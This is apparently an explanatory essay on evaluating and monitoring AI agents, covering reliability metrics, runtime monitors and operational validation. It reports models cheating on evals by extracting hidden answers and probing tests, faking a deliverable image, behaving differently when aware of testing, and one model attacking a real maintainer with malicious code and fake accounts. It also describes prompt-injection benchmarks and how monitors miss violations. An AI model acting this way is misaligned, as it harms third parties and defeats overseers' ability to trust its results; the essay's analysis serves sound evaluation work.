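Suppose agent A always fails the same fifth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing any given task. An engineer picks a task at random and runs each agent on it five times.

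| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in one run | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

The last figure for agent B is 0.8^5. The table uses pass@k in Anthropic's sense. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. A programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps the best one cares about pass@k. El Filali and Bedar call pass^k the true measure of readiness for an agent that works without supervision. In their example, an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%.

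They describe the 34.3% as the chance of handling three consecutive requests without failure, which is a little misleading because customers mostly bring different requests. Agents A and B would each have a 51% chance of getting three randomly drawn requests all right, and each would fail one customer in five. The shop can identify the fifth of requests that agent A gets wrong and send those to staff, but there is no such group for agent B.

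The pass^k formula in El Filali and Bedar raises the observed success rate to the power k. It has to be applied to each task separately, because applying it to the overall 80% gives 33% for both agents. Even then, it overestimates pass^k when there are few runs per task. If an engineer runs agent B five times on each task, the formula will give about 48% on average instead of 33%, because lucky results raise the average more than unlucky ones lower it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) addresses this by fitting a statistical model to how success rates vary across tasks. With five runs per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80.

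### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The Princeton group's own study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), applied repeated runs on a larger scale. It tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

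Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where the model allowed it, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding errors that vary with the load on the provider's servers. To make conditions harder, they had GPT-4o reword every task five ways, made the tools fail with a probability of 20% (through timeouts, for example), and in other runs changed the names and data formats in the tools. They also asked each agent afterwards how confident it was that it had succeeded, and used a language model to check the traces for rule violations.

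Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months. Reliability, scored from consistency, robustness and how well agents predicted their own failures, rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.

Most of the agents handled broken tools and changed formats well. Reworded requests caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models. The researchers find this counterintuitive, and it is a problem for a shop because customers will describe a cracked phone case in many different ways.

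Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that when they claimed 80% confidence, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. However, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet nobody can use its reports to find the failures. The study therefore separately measured discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models had become worse.

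The most recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. For every model, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The finding about consistency needs some caution because the measure scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. The study scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the maximum, as does one that succeeds in all five. If a new model succeeds in three of five runs on a task that its predecessor always failed, its users are better off, but the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from models that used to fail hard tasks every time and now sometimes succeed. This may also help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which the study attributes to larger models having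 more ways to solve a task.

The paper lists other limits. It used two benchmarks and one harness for each, and a different harness might have given different results. The verdicts on broken rules come from a language model, which can make mistakes. The study also used only 26 τ-bench tasks. By the zero-failure bound, even a model that broke no rule on any of them could have a violation rate of up to 11% on similar tasks.

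### Trial tasks and real work

Someone who uses an eval to predict what an agent will do for real customers assumes that the trial tasks resemble the real ones. Trial tasks can easily be the wrong length. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it will make at least one in about 1% of ten-step trials and about 39% of 500-step jobs.

OpenAI faced this problem when it paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, following several incidents. It recommends that an eval match both the mix and the length of runs in real use. Its staff turned the observed failures into new eval tasks and found that improving on those tasks led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. Such tasks are good for checking whether a fix has worked. But because the engineers chose them from past failures, the failure rate on them doesn't indicate the rate in ordinary use.

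OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes another remedy, which is to take recent conversations with a model already in use, remove the identifying details, and simulate how the new model would have handled them. For an established agent, this is close to the random draw described above. A shop launching its first agent has no such conversations, and the letters its human staff have received may not be much like what people type to a machine.

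### Graders that miscount

Grading errors matter more as agents get better. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and the grader wrongly fails 2% of good runs, the eval will show a success rate of about 97%, and two-thirds of the recorded failures will be the grader's mistakes. When no run passes a task, El Filali and Bedar advise suspecting a broken task or grader before concluding that the agent can't do it.

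The errors in τ-bench distorted accuracy scores and also made nearly every agent look worse at predicting its own failures, as Rabanser and colleagues found when they compared the full benchmark with the 26 sound tasks. On a flawed task, an agent could do the job correctly, report high confidence and be marked as overconfident because the answer key was wrong.

An eval can also err in the other direction, by passing an agent that didn't do the work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how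 it detected and treated these cheating attempts. An evaluator who reads only the scores would count such runs as successes.

### Models that recognise a test

Even with good tasks and a sound grader, a model may behave differently because it has noticed that it is in an eval. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that stated awareness had risen from 1–2% in one Claude model to 20.6% in experimental models. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour.

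The opposite happened in July 2026, when a model treated real people as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

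To find out how much the mistaken belief contributed, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed that run at the institute without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model would rely on just before the attack, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool replies. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules or harm anyone.

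After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking. With 16 edits, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. An eval consisting of such questions would have been badly misleading about how these models act.

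The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. Better training may explain this, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 reasoning more often that it might be under evaluation. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' behaviour. The attack rate alone can't settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks in a simulation but differ on what the model would do in real work.

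Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evals and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evals. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The right purpose raised the success rate substantially and a wrong one lowered it.

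SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 92% when the stated purpose was to check whether it respected warnings and 18% when it was to check resistance to prompt injection. A likely reason is that a model looking for planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it.

Test awareness can bias a score in either direction, and developers don't always publish the size of the error, so an evaluator can't correct for it by marking every score down a little. Anthropic reviewed its Mythos 5.2 model and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's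 behaviour. It is more useful to compare rates in evals with rates in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did and OpenAI has begun to do regularly.

### What a rate is good for

Despite all this, El Filali and Bedar argue that evals should be a core part of developing an agent, not a final check. They say teams without evals learn about problems from angry users and incidents, and become afraid to change anything. With evals, teams can measure the effect of a new prompt or model. El Filali and Bedar want organisations to use the results when deciding whether to release an agent, withdraw it or give it more freedom. They also advise starting early with a small set of tasks, since early changes tend to have large effects.

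The arithmetic supports that last point. If a new prompt takes an agent from 10 successes in 20 tasks to 18, the difference is about three standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Later improvements are harder to detect. To tell an agent that succeeds 92% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, an engineer needs roughly 1,600 tasks for each version, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same ones.

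The main objection is that a success rate leaves out what happens when the agent is wrong. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) argues that even a statistically rigorous performance score is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent, because it measures how often the model is right and not whether anyone can catch its errors. Two refund agents might each succeed 97% of the time, but if one expresses doubt before most of its mistakes, staff can step in. The Princeton study's discrimination scores are an attempt to measure this, but they are not yet good enough for a shop to rely on an agent's own doubts.

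A rate is the right kind of number for deciding whether to launch the agent, because that decision covers thousands of future requests. But a rate can't settle a dispute about one payment or one of Panayotov's bank breaks. If an auditor asks whether anyone approved the €340 that went out on Tuesday, someone has to look at what the agent did in that run.

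## Runtime verification: whether a particular run obeyed the rules

An employee can check the €340 refund paid on Tuesday by opening the trace and looking for the approval. That works for one payment, but the shop gets 1,000 requests for large refunds a month, and people who read traces all day will miss things. In runtime verification, a monitor reads the traces instead. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict.

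A monitor needs only the trace, so it works even when nobody can analyse the system's internals. But each verdict covers a single run, whereas a mathematical proof would cover every possible run.

A run can break the rules and still reach the right outcome, so checking the outcome can't replace checking the trace. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers questions about a program's code. In one, the agent searches the files, reads them and answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory without opening a file. Anyone who grades only the answer will pass both runs, although the answer from memory could be wrong once someone changes the code. The refund agent can also pay a customer the right amount without asking anyone for approval.

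### The refund rule as a formula

In words, the rule is that always, for every order, a refund above €200 implies an earlier approval of that order. Temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, has a compact way to write this:

□ ∀ order, amount: (refund(order, amount) ∧ amount > 200) → ♦ approved(order)

Here □ means "at every point in the run", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", → "implies", and ♦ "at this point or earlier". The words *refund* and *approved* name types of event, with each event's details in brackets.

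The variable *order* appears on both sides of the arrow, which ties each refund to its own approval. Leucker and Schallhart give a similar example, a rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Without a variable for the file, a program could open one file, close a different one and still satisfy the formula.

Next, a piece of code turns the raw trace into typed events, because the formula can refer only to these. The monitor then reads the events in order. This is a compliant run:

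| Step in the trace | Typed event | Approved orders so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for €340 back on order 1001 | None | None | No violation |
| Agent looks up order 1001 | None | None | No violation |
| Approvals tool returns an employee's approval for order 1001 | approved(1001) | 1001 | No violation |
| Agent pays €340 on order 1001 | refund(1001, 340) | 1001 | No violation |

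In a violating run, the agent might mistype the order number when it asks for approval. An employee approves a refund on order 1010, which produces the event approved(1010), but the agent pays €340 on order 1001. The monitor then looks for 1001 among the approved orders, finds only 1010 and reports a violation. Both runs contain an approval followed by a €340 payment, so a check that looked only at the sequence of tools would miss the difference. An approval for order 1001 that arrives five minutes later doesn't undo the violation, because the rule requires approval before payment.

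This formula is still looser than the shop's specification, which also requires the approval to cover the amount. An engineer can fix that by adding a limit to each approval event and comparing the payment with that limit. The approval events must also come from the register or the approvals tool. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

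The code that produces the typed events needs its own deterministic tests. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sorted tool calls into types by looking for keywords in the tools' names. One keyword for approvals was "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), but those letters also occur in "Slack". Whenever an agent invited someone to Slack, the monitor counted the invitation as an approval and raised no alarms for the rest of the run. The researchers corrected this and a similar mistake only after calculating their first results. The corrections raised the share of successful attacks that the monitor flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%.

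### During the run or afterwards

Leucker and Schallhart distinguish online monitoring, which checks a run as it happens, from offline monitoring, which checks a recording. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built a checker that does both and proved that, for rules like the refund rule, it gives the same verdict on a live run as on its recording.

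Checking the day's traces overnight is easier to set up, can't slow the agent down, and is enough to answer the auditor, but it finds a payment that broke the rules only after the money has gone. A live monitor can alert staff within seconds, and a gate can use the monitor's verdict to block the payment.

### What an unfinished run can settle

A live monitor can check only the part of a run that has happened so far, so Leucker and Schallhart give it three possible verdicts. The verdict is "false" if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

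An unapproved €340 payment makes the verdict on the refund rule permanently false. Until that happens, the verdict is inconclusive because the agent's next call could break the rule. "No violation" in the table therefore means "none so far". Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which means that every violation becomes certain at some definite point in the run.

Some rules can be satisfied for good before a run ends. For example, once the agent completes the identity check without having paid a refund, it can no longer break the rule "No refund before the identity check."

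The rule "Every complaint eventually gets a reply" is much harder to monitor. An unanswered complaint might get its reply at the next step, so a monitor can't conclude from an unfinished run that the agent broke the rule. It can't conclude that the agent kept the rule either, since another complaint might arrive and go unanswered. The verdict would always be inconclusive, and therefore of little use. Leucker and Schallhart suggest dividing "inconclusive" into "presumably true", when no complaint is waiting for a reply, and "presumably false", when one is.

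Because agent runs end, a monitor can check whether an agent obeyed a rule that something must "eventually" happen. In the system that Xiao and colleagues built, a missing reply counts as pending during the session and as a failure once the session closes. Before it closes, the system reminds the agent of anything still pending. Elkoussy and Perez likewise wait until the run is over to check "eventually" rules.

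The shop then has to decide when a run is over. If another program emails the refund confirmations the next morning, a monitor that closes the trace at the end of the chat will report every refund as unconfirmed.

A deadline also solves the problem, because a rule like "reply within 24 hours" is broken at a definite time if no reply has been sent. But checking a deadline requires the time of each event, which published agent traces often don't record.

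### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues studied how well a few general formulas could detect attacks on agents. They used traces that other researchers had published, rather than running agents themselves, and replayed them through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal formulas with variables and time limits.

Most of the traces came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The main analysis used 6,680 runs with an attack and 123 without, all by agents built on GPT-4o. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the 6,680. Another 483 traces came from STAC, a collection of attacks in which each tool call looks harmless until a final harmful step.

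The researchers wrote five formulas with the same structure as the refund rule, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action. The types were deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
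| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of its algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains as MonPoly. This is good evidence that MonPoly applied the formulas correctly, but no evidence that the formulas are good at picking out attacks, because all four monitors used the same rule on the same events.

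The figure for harmless runs is the least precise, with a 95% interval from 22% to 38%, and it varied a lot between tasks. In banking, the formulas flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs, because an agent doing banking tasks has to move money.

A live monitor would often have had little time to act. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a formula flagged something before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 18%, a formula flagged only that last call.

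### Missing approvals and missing times

Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the traces, not the logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message to set the task and has no later chance to approve anything, and none of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval. A formula that flags risky actions without an earlier approval therefore flags every risky action. A list of keywords would have flagged the same runs. In STAC, only 6 of the 483 chains contained a call that looked like an approval.

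Agent traces can record a user's explicit permission. The researchers also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where simulated customers talk with the agent throughout. In 52.5% of them, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how well the formulas detect them.

None of the attack collections records times, so the researchers had to write their own logs to try out rules with time limits. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly correctly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged one 48 hours after it. The test shows that the formulas can express such rules, but it doesn't measure how often real agents break them.

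Better formulas were possible where the traces held more information. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the attacker's email. A formula that flags only transfers to unknown payees can distinguish the two. It raised false alarms in 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general formula about moving money, but detection fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the change removed 75 false alarms.

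Kekatos and colleagues want future traces to record twelve things about each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the type of action, the object, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, a session number, the state before, the state after, and how far to trust the source. They argue that this would take little extra work, since the harness has all this information when the agent calls a tool. However, the approval field will stay empty if nobody gets a chance to approve anything. Someone could also tamper with the trace, so an organization that relies on a monitor has to protect the trace as well.

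Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs with rules written for that benchmark's tasks. The rules flagged a consequential call if its target came from a tool's output and was not one of the task's legitimate targets. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, blocking these calls would have cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and disrupted one harmless task. One disrupted task is far better than a 29.3% false alarm rate, but the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A shop has no such list for future requests and should expect worse results.

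### Seven true alarms among 2,900 false ones

Suppose 10 of the shop's 10,000 runs in a month are successful attacks, and the shop's monitor has the AgentDojo rates. It will flag 70.1% of the 10 attacks, or about 7, and 29.3% of the other 9,990 runs, or about 2,927. About one alarm in 420 will be an attack. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, staff will spend about 245 hours a month to find seven attacks, and the monitor will miss the other three.

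This calculation applies benchmark rates to a hypothetical deployment, and a real shop's rates could be very different. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact figures. Even a monitor that caught all ten attacks would raise about 290 false alarms for each true one. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 7 of the 9,990 harmless runs, or 0.07%.

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be. The paper is about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and it long predates agents built on language models.

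Recent detectors for agents have the same difficulty. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that caught 63% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of good ones. A quarter of its alarms would be right if 5% of an agent's runs failed, but only 6% would be right if 1% failed. The paper recommends setting a detector's threshold according to how many alarms the staff can handle.

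The base-rate problem arises when people use a broken rule as a sign of something else, such as an attack. The 36 harmless AgentDojo runs contained risky actions with no recorded approval, so the monitor correctly reported that they broke the rule. If the shop cares about the rule itself, an unapproved €340 payment is a true alarm whether or not an attacker caused it.

Most of the remaining false alarms will come from gaps in the record. If employees give 2% of approvals by phone and nobody logs them, 1,000 large refunds will produce about 20 false alarms. The shop can fix that by logging the calls, but not by changing the formula.

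### Choosing a specification language

Temporal logic suits rules about order and history but is awkward for checking whether a report contains a password. Ferrando therefore argues that different kinds of monitor should check the same run, each receiving the events it needs.

Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it attempts a repair, it must have approval and a recent checkpoint (a saved state to return to). It may send reports only to listed addresses, and the reports must not contain secrets. One monitor, written in temporal logic, checked the run's history and whether trusted code had marked a report as secret. The other, an ordinary program, checked the report's address and text. Ferrando tested them on scripted sequences of 34 requests, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe requests. Together they caught all six and rejected none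 of the 28 safe ones. The result shows that the monitors can complement each other, but not how much a second monitor would add in practice, because Ferrando wrote the sequences to exercise both.

The choice of events can matter as much as the choice of language. In another of Ferrando's experiments, each report needed an approval for its own incident. When the incident numbers were removed from the events, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B, because this looked the same as a permitted sequence. When the monitor received the reports but not the approvals, it rejected both legitimate reports. If two runs give a monitor identical events but need different verdicts, it will get at least one of them wrong, whatever formula it uses.

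Filtering can also distort time limits that are counted in events. Suppose a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If an engineer removes some seemingly irrelevant events to save work, an approval that was too old may then fall within the limit.

For one refund rule, the shop probably doesn't need a specification language, since a script would be simpler. Kekatos and colleagues accept that an ordinary program with a memory could apply their payee rule. The advantage of a formula is that people can review it separately from the code and an existing monitor can apply it. Formulas become more attractive when there are dozens of rules, partly because software can check them for conflicts, as Xiao and colleagues do with their rule library.

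### What a clean verdict leaves open

A monitor checks only the rules that someone has written down. An agent that pays a €300 refund as two refunds of €150 satisfies the formula above. In the STAC study, 136 of the 483 attack chains ended in an action outside the five types, such as editing a spam filter, so no formula applied. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, lists translating ordinary language into formal rules among the field's open problems. Xiao and colleagues have a language model draft the formulas and translate them back into plain language for people to review.

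A list of rules can also include some that hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues checked successful runs from τ²-bench against 37 rules from its customer-service policies. Nearly all of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With this rule included, there was no task on which the model succeeded and kept every rule in all four attempts. Without it, the model did so on between 19% and 59% of tasks, depending on the type of service. The monitor was right in both cases, and only the people responsible for the policy can decide which figure matters.

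*Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), explains that a monitor typically sees only part of what a system does, so it may be unable to tell a faulty run from a good one. For example, if someone enters an approval with a colleague's password, the refund agent's trace looks normal. The 37 rules for τ²-bench include only those that a program could check from the tools' names, their inputs and the order of the calls. They exclude rules that depended on facts in the customer database.

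The meaning of what an agent writes is also hard to check this way. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe by people. The five general formulas flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records involve problems such as bad advice or leaked private information, which don't show in the structure of a trace. Xiao and colleagues used more specific rules and caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were in fact unsafe. They based those rules on R-Judge's own list of risks, so the rules might do worse on unfamiliar cases. Still, the gap suggests that the detection rate was low partly because the five formulas were so general.

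Finally, a verdict describes a run that has already happened, but a month of verdicts can serve as an eval. If the monitor checks 1,000 different large refunds and finds no violation, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate of about 0.3%, or three violations in the next 1,000 refunds. That bound assumes a complete record, independent runs, an unchanged agent system, and customers and orders like this month's.

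## Operational validation: whether the system does its job in real use

If the monitor finds no violation among a month's 1,000 large refunds, the shop knows that its agent kept the €200 rule, but not whether the rule is any good or whether customers are getting what they are owed. Operational validation investigates those two questions, and a system can fail it even when every test, eval and monitor gives a good result.

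The limit itself may be wrong. If most undeserved refunds are between €120 and €190, a €200 limit misses them and needlessly delays refunds to honest customers with a broken €220 item.

The approver may also stop reading the requests. A thousand approvals a month is about 48 per working day, or four hours of work at five minutes each. An employee with other work to do may start spending only a few seconds on each request before clicking "approve". The register then holds a valid entry for every payment and the monitor reports no violations, although nobody has examined the requests.

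Other customers may give up. Someone who closes the chat when the agent asks for a third photograph gets no money, so there is no payment to check. The shop's eval may miss this if its simulated customers answer every question patiently, and an abandoned request looks like a saving in the accounts.

Organisations can look for such problems in several ways, from asking experts about finished work to watching the agent in real use. Methods closer to real use can reveal more about these problems, but they also expose more real customers to the agent's mistakes.

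### Whether an expert would accept the work

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to judge models' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in which OpenAI found many faulty tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

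The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% means the maintainers accepted a model's changes as often as the human ones. On this scale, the models' merge scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

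Some changes were rejected only because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug. Claude Opus 4 got barely more changes merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality, and those are presumably easier to fix.

The 68% figure suggests that an expert's verdict on one piece of work is noisy. A study without human work for comparison would have counted rejections caused by the reviewers' fussiness as failures by the agents. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted changes that met this lower threshold as successes for the models too, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the benchmark.

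The review also differed from real maintenance. The bug reports were old, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise after comments. METR therefore doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Newer models may well have a smaller gap, but a buyer would need a new review to know that.

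Some benchmarks now grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched one, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a FrontierCode 2.0 score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Whether a maintainer would merge a change is a better standard than whether it passes hidden tests, but the benchmark still uses a fixed set of tasks, and nobody has to maintain the resulting code for years afterward.

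An organisation can also try agents on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes such a trial at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its own index of model capabilities. The trial counts as validation because its verdict is about Epoch's own work, judged by Epoch's own standard.

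### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can produce acceptable freelance work in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

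The researchers first tried a detailed checklist for each project. They found that an agent's work, especially in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The checklist was effectively a specification, and its failure illustrates why someone also has to check whether the work serves its purpose.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many agents delivered corrupt files, or eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

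The rest of the agent system improved along with the model. For the 15.8% result, the evaluators gave the agent more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or spending reached the limit. For Fable 5, that limit was $150 a project, not far below the median price of the human work. A client who gave the same model less time and a smaller budget would probably get a lower rate.

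People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older agents until it accepted about 3% of their work, matching the rate of human evaluators. On two newer models, the judge was too lenient. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. The model was actually a malformed block, which only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough for comparing agents, but not for deciding whether one is fit to use.

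Human graders can agree often without grading reliably if nearly all the work is unacceptable, as it was when Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that the best agents succeed on about two projects in five, and the researchers expect it to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

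The index is closer to validation than most benchmarks because the projects are mostly real commissions and the standard is whether a client would accept the work, though no actual client takes part. The index excludes work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every brief also contains enough information to finish the job, which real clients often don't provide.

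A real client would also have to identify the unacceptable work. The evaluators needed 11 minutes per project on average, even though they could compare the agent's version with the professional's side by side. A client who uses an agent to avoid paying a professional has no such version for comparison, and at a 41.3% success rate would have to reject more than half of the agent's work.

### Shadow running

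The refund agent's next step towards real use is shadow running. The agent receives every real request and proposes a decision, but nobody acts on its proposals. Staff handle the customers as before, and an engineer compares their decisions with the agent's.

This tests the agent on the shop's real mix of complaints, including kinds nobody thought of when writing the trial tasks, at no risk to customers. However, the staff can be wrong too, so a disagreement isn't necessarily the agent's mistake. If the agent and staff disagree on 4% of 10,000 requests, someone has to judge those 400 cases, preferably without knowing which decision came from the agent. The staff also mustn't see the agent's proposals before deciding, because they may copy them and raise the agreement rate even if the agent is wrong.

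The bigger weakness of shadow running is that the agent can't affect the conversation. Suppose the agent would have asked for a photograph, but the employee asks for the order number. The customer's next message answers the employee, and from then on the agent is reading a conversation it wouldn't have had. Shadow running therefore works well for decisions made from a complete file, such as whether to pay a written claim for €340, but it can't show whether customers would have given up on the agent.

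### Staged pilots

A staged pilot lets the agent's decisions take effect, at first for only a few customers. The shop might give the agent 5% of requests for a month, with an employee confirming each payment, then stop requiring confirmation for small refunds, and then raise the share to 25%. The shop should decide in advance which results would make it stop the pilot, because after a few months the people involved will probably want to continue.

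A pilot is the first chance to see how customers respond to the agent itself. But a pilot that handles 5% of the shop's requests covers only 500 a month, so a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will probably not appear in a month.

A small pilot can also be too easy for the staff. An approver with 50 large refunds a month will probably read them all, and especially carefully if the manager is watching the pilot. The same person may stop reading them when the agent handles everything and the number rises to 1,000. The full launch can therefore go badly after a successful pilot, even if the agent hasn't changed. To check for this, the shop can slip a few requests that should be refused into the approver's queue at each stage and count how many get approved.

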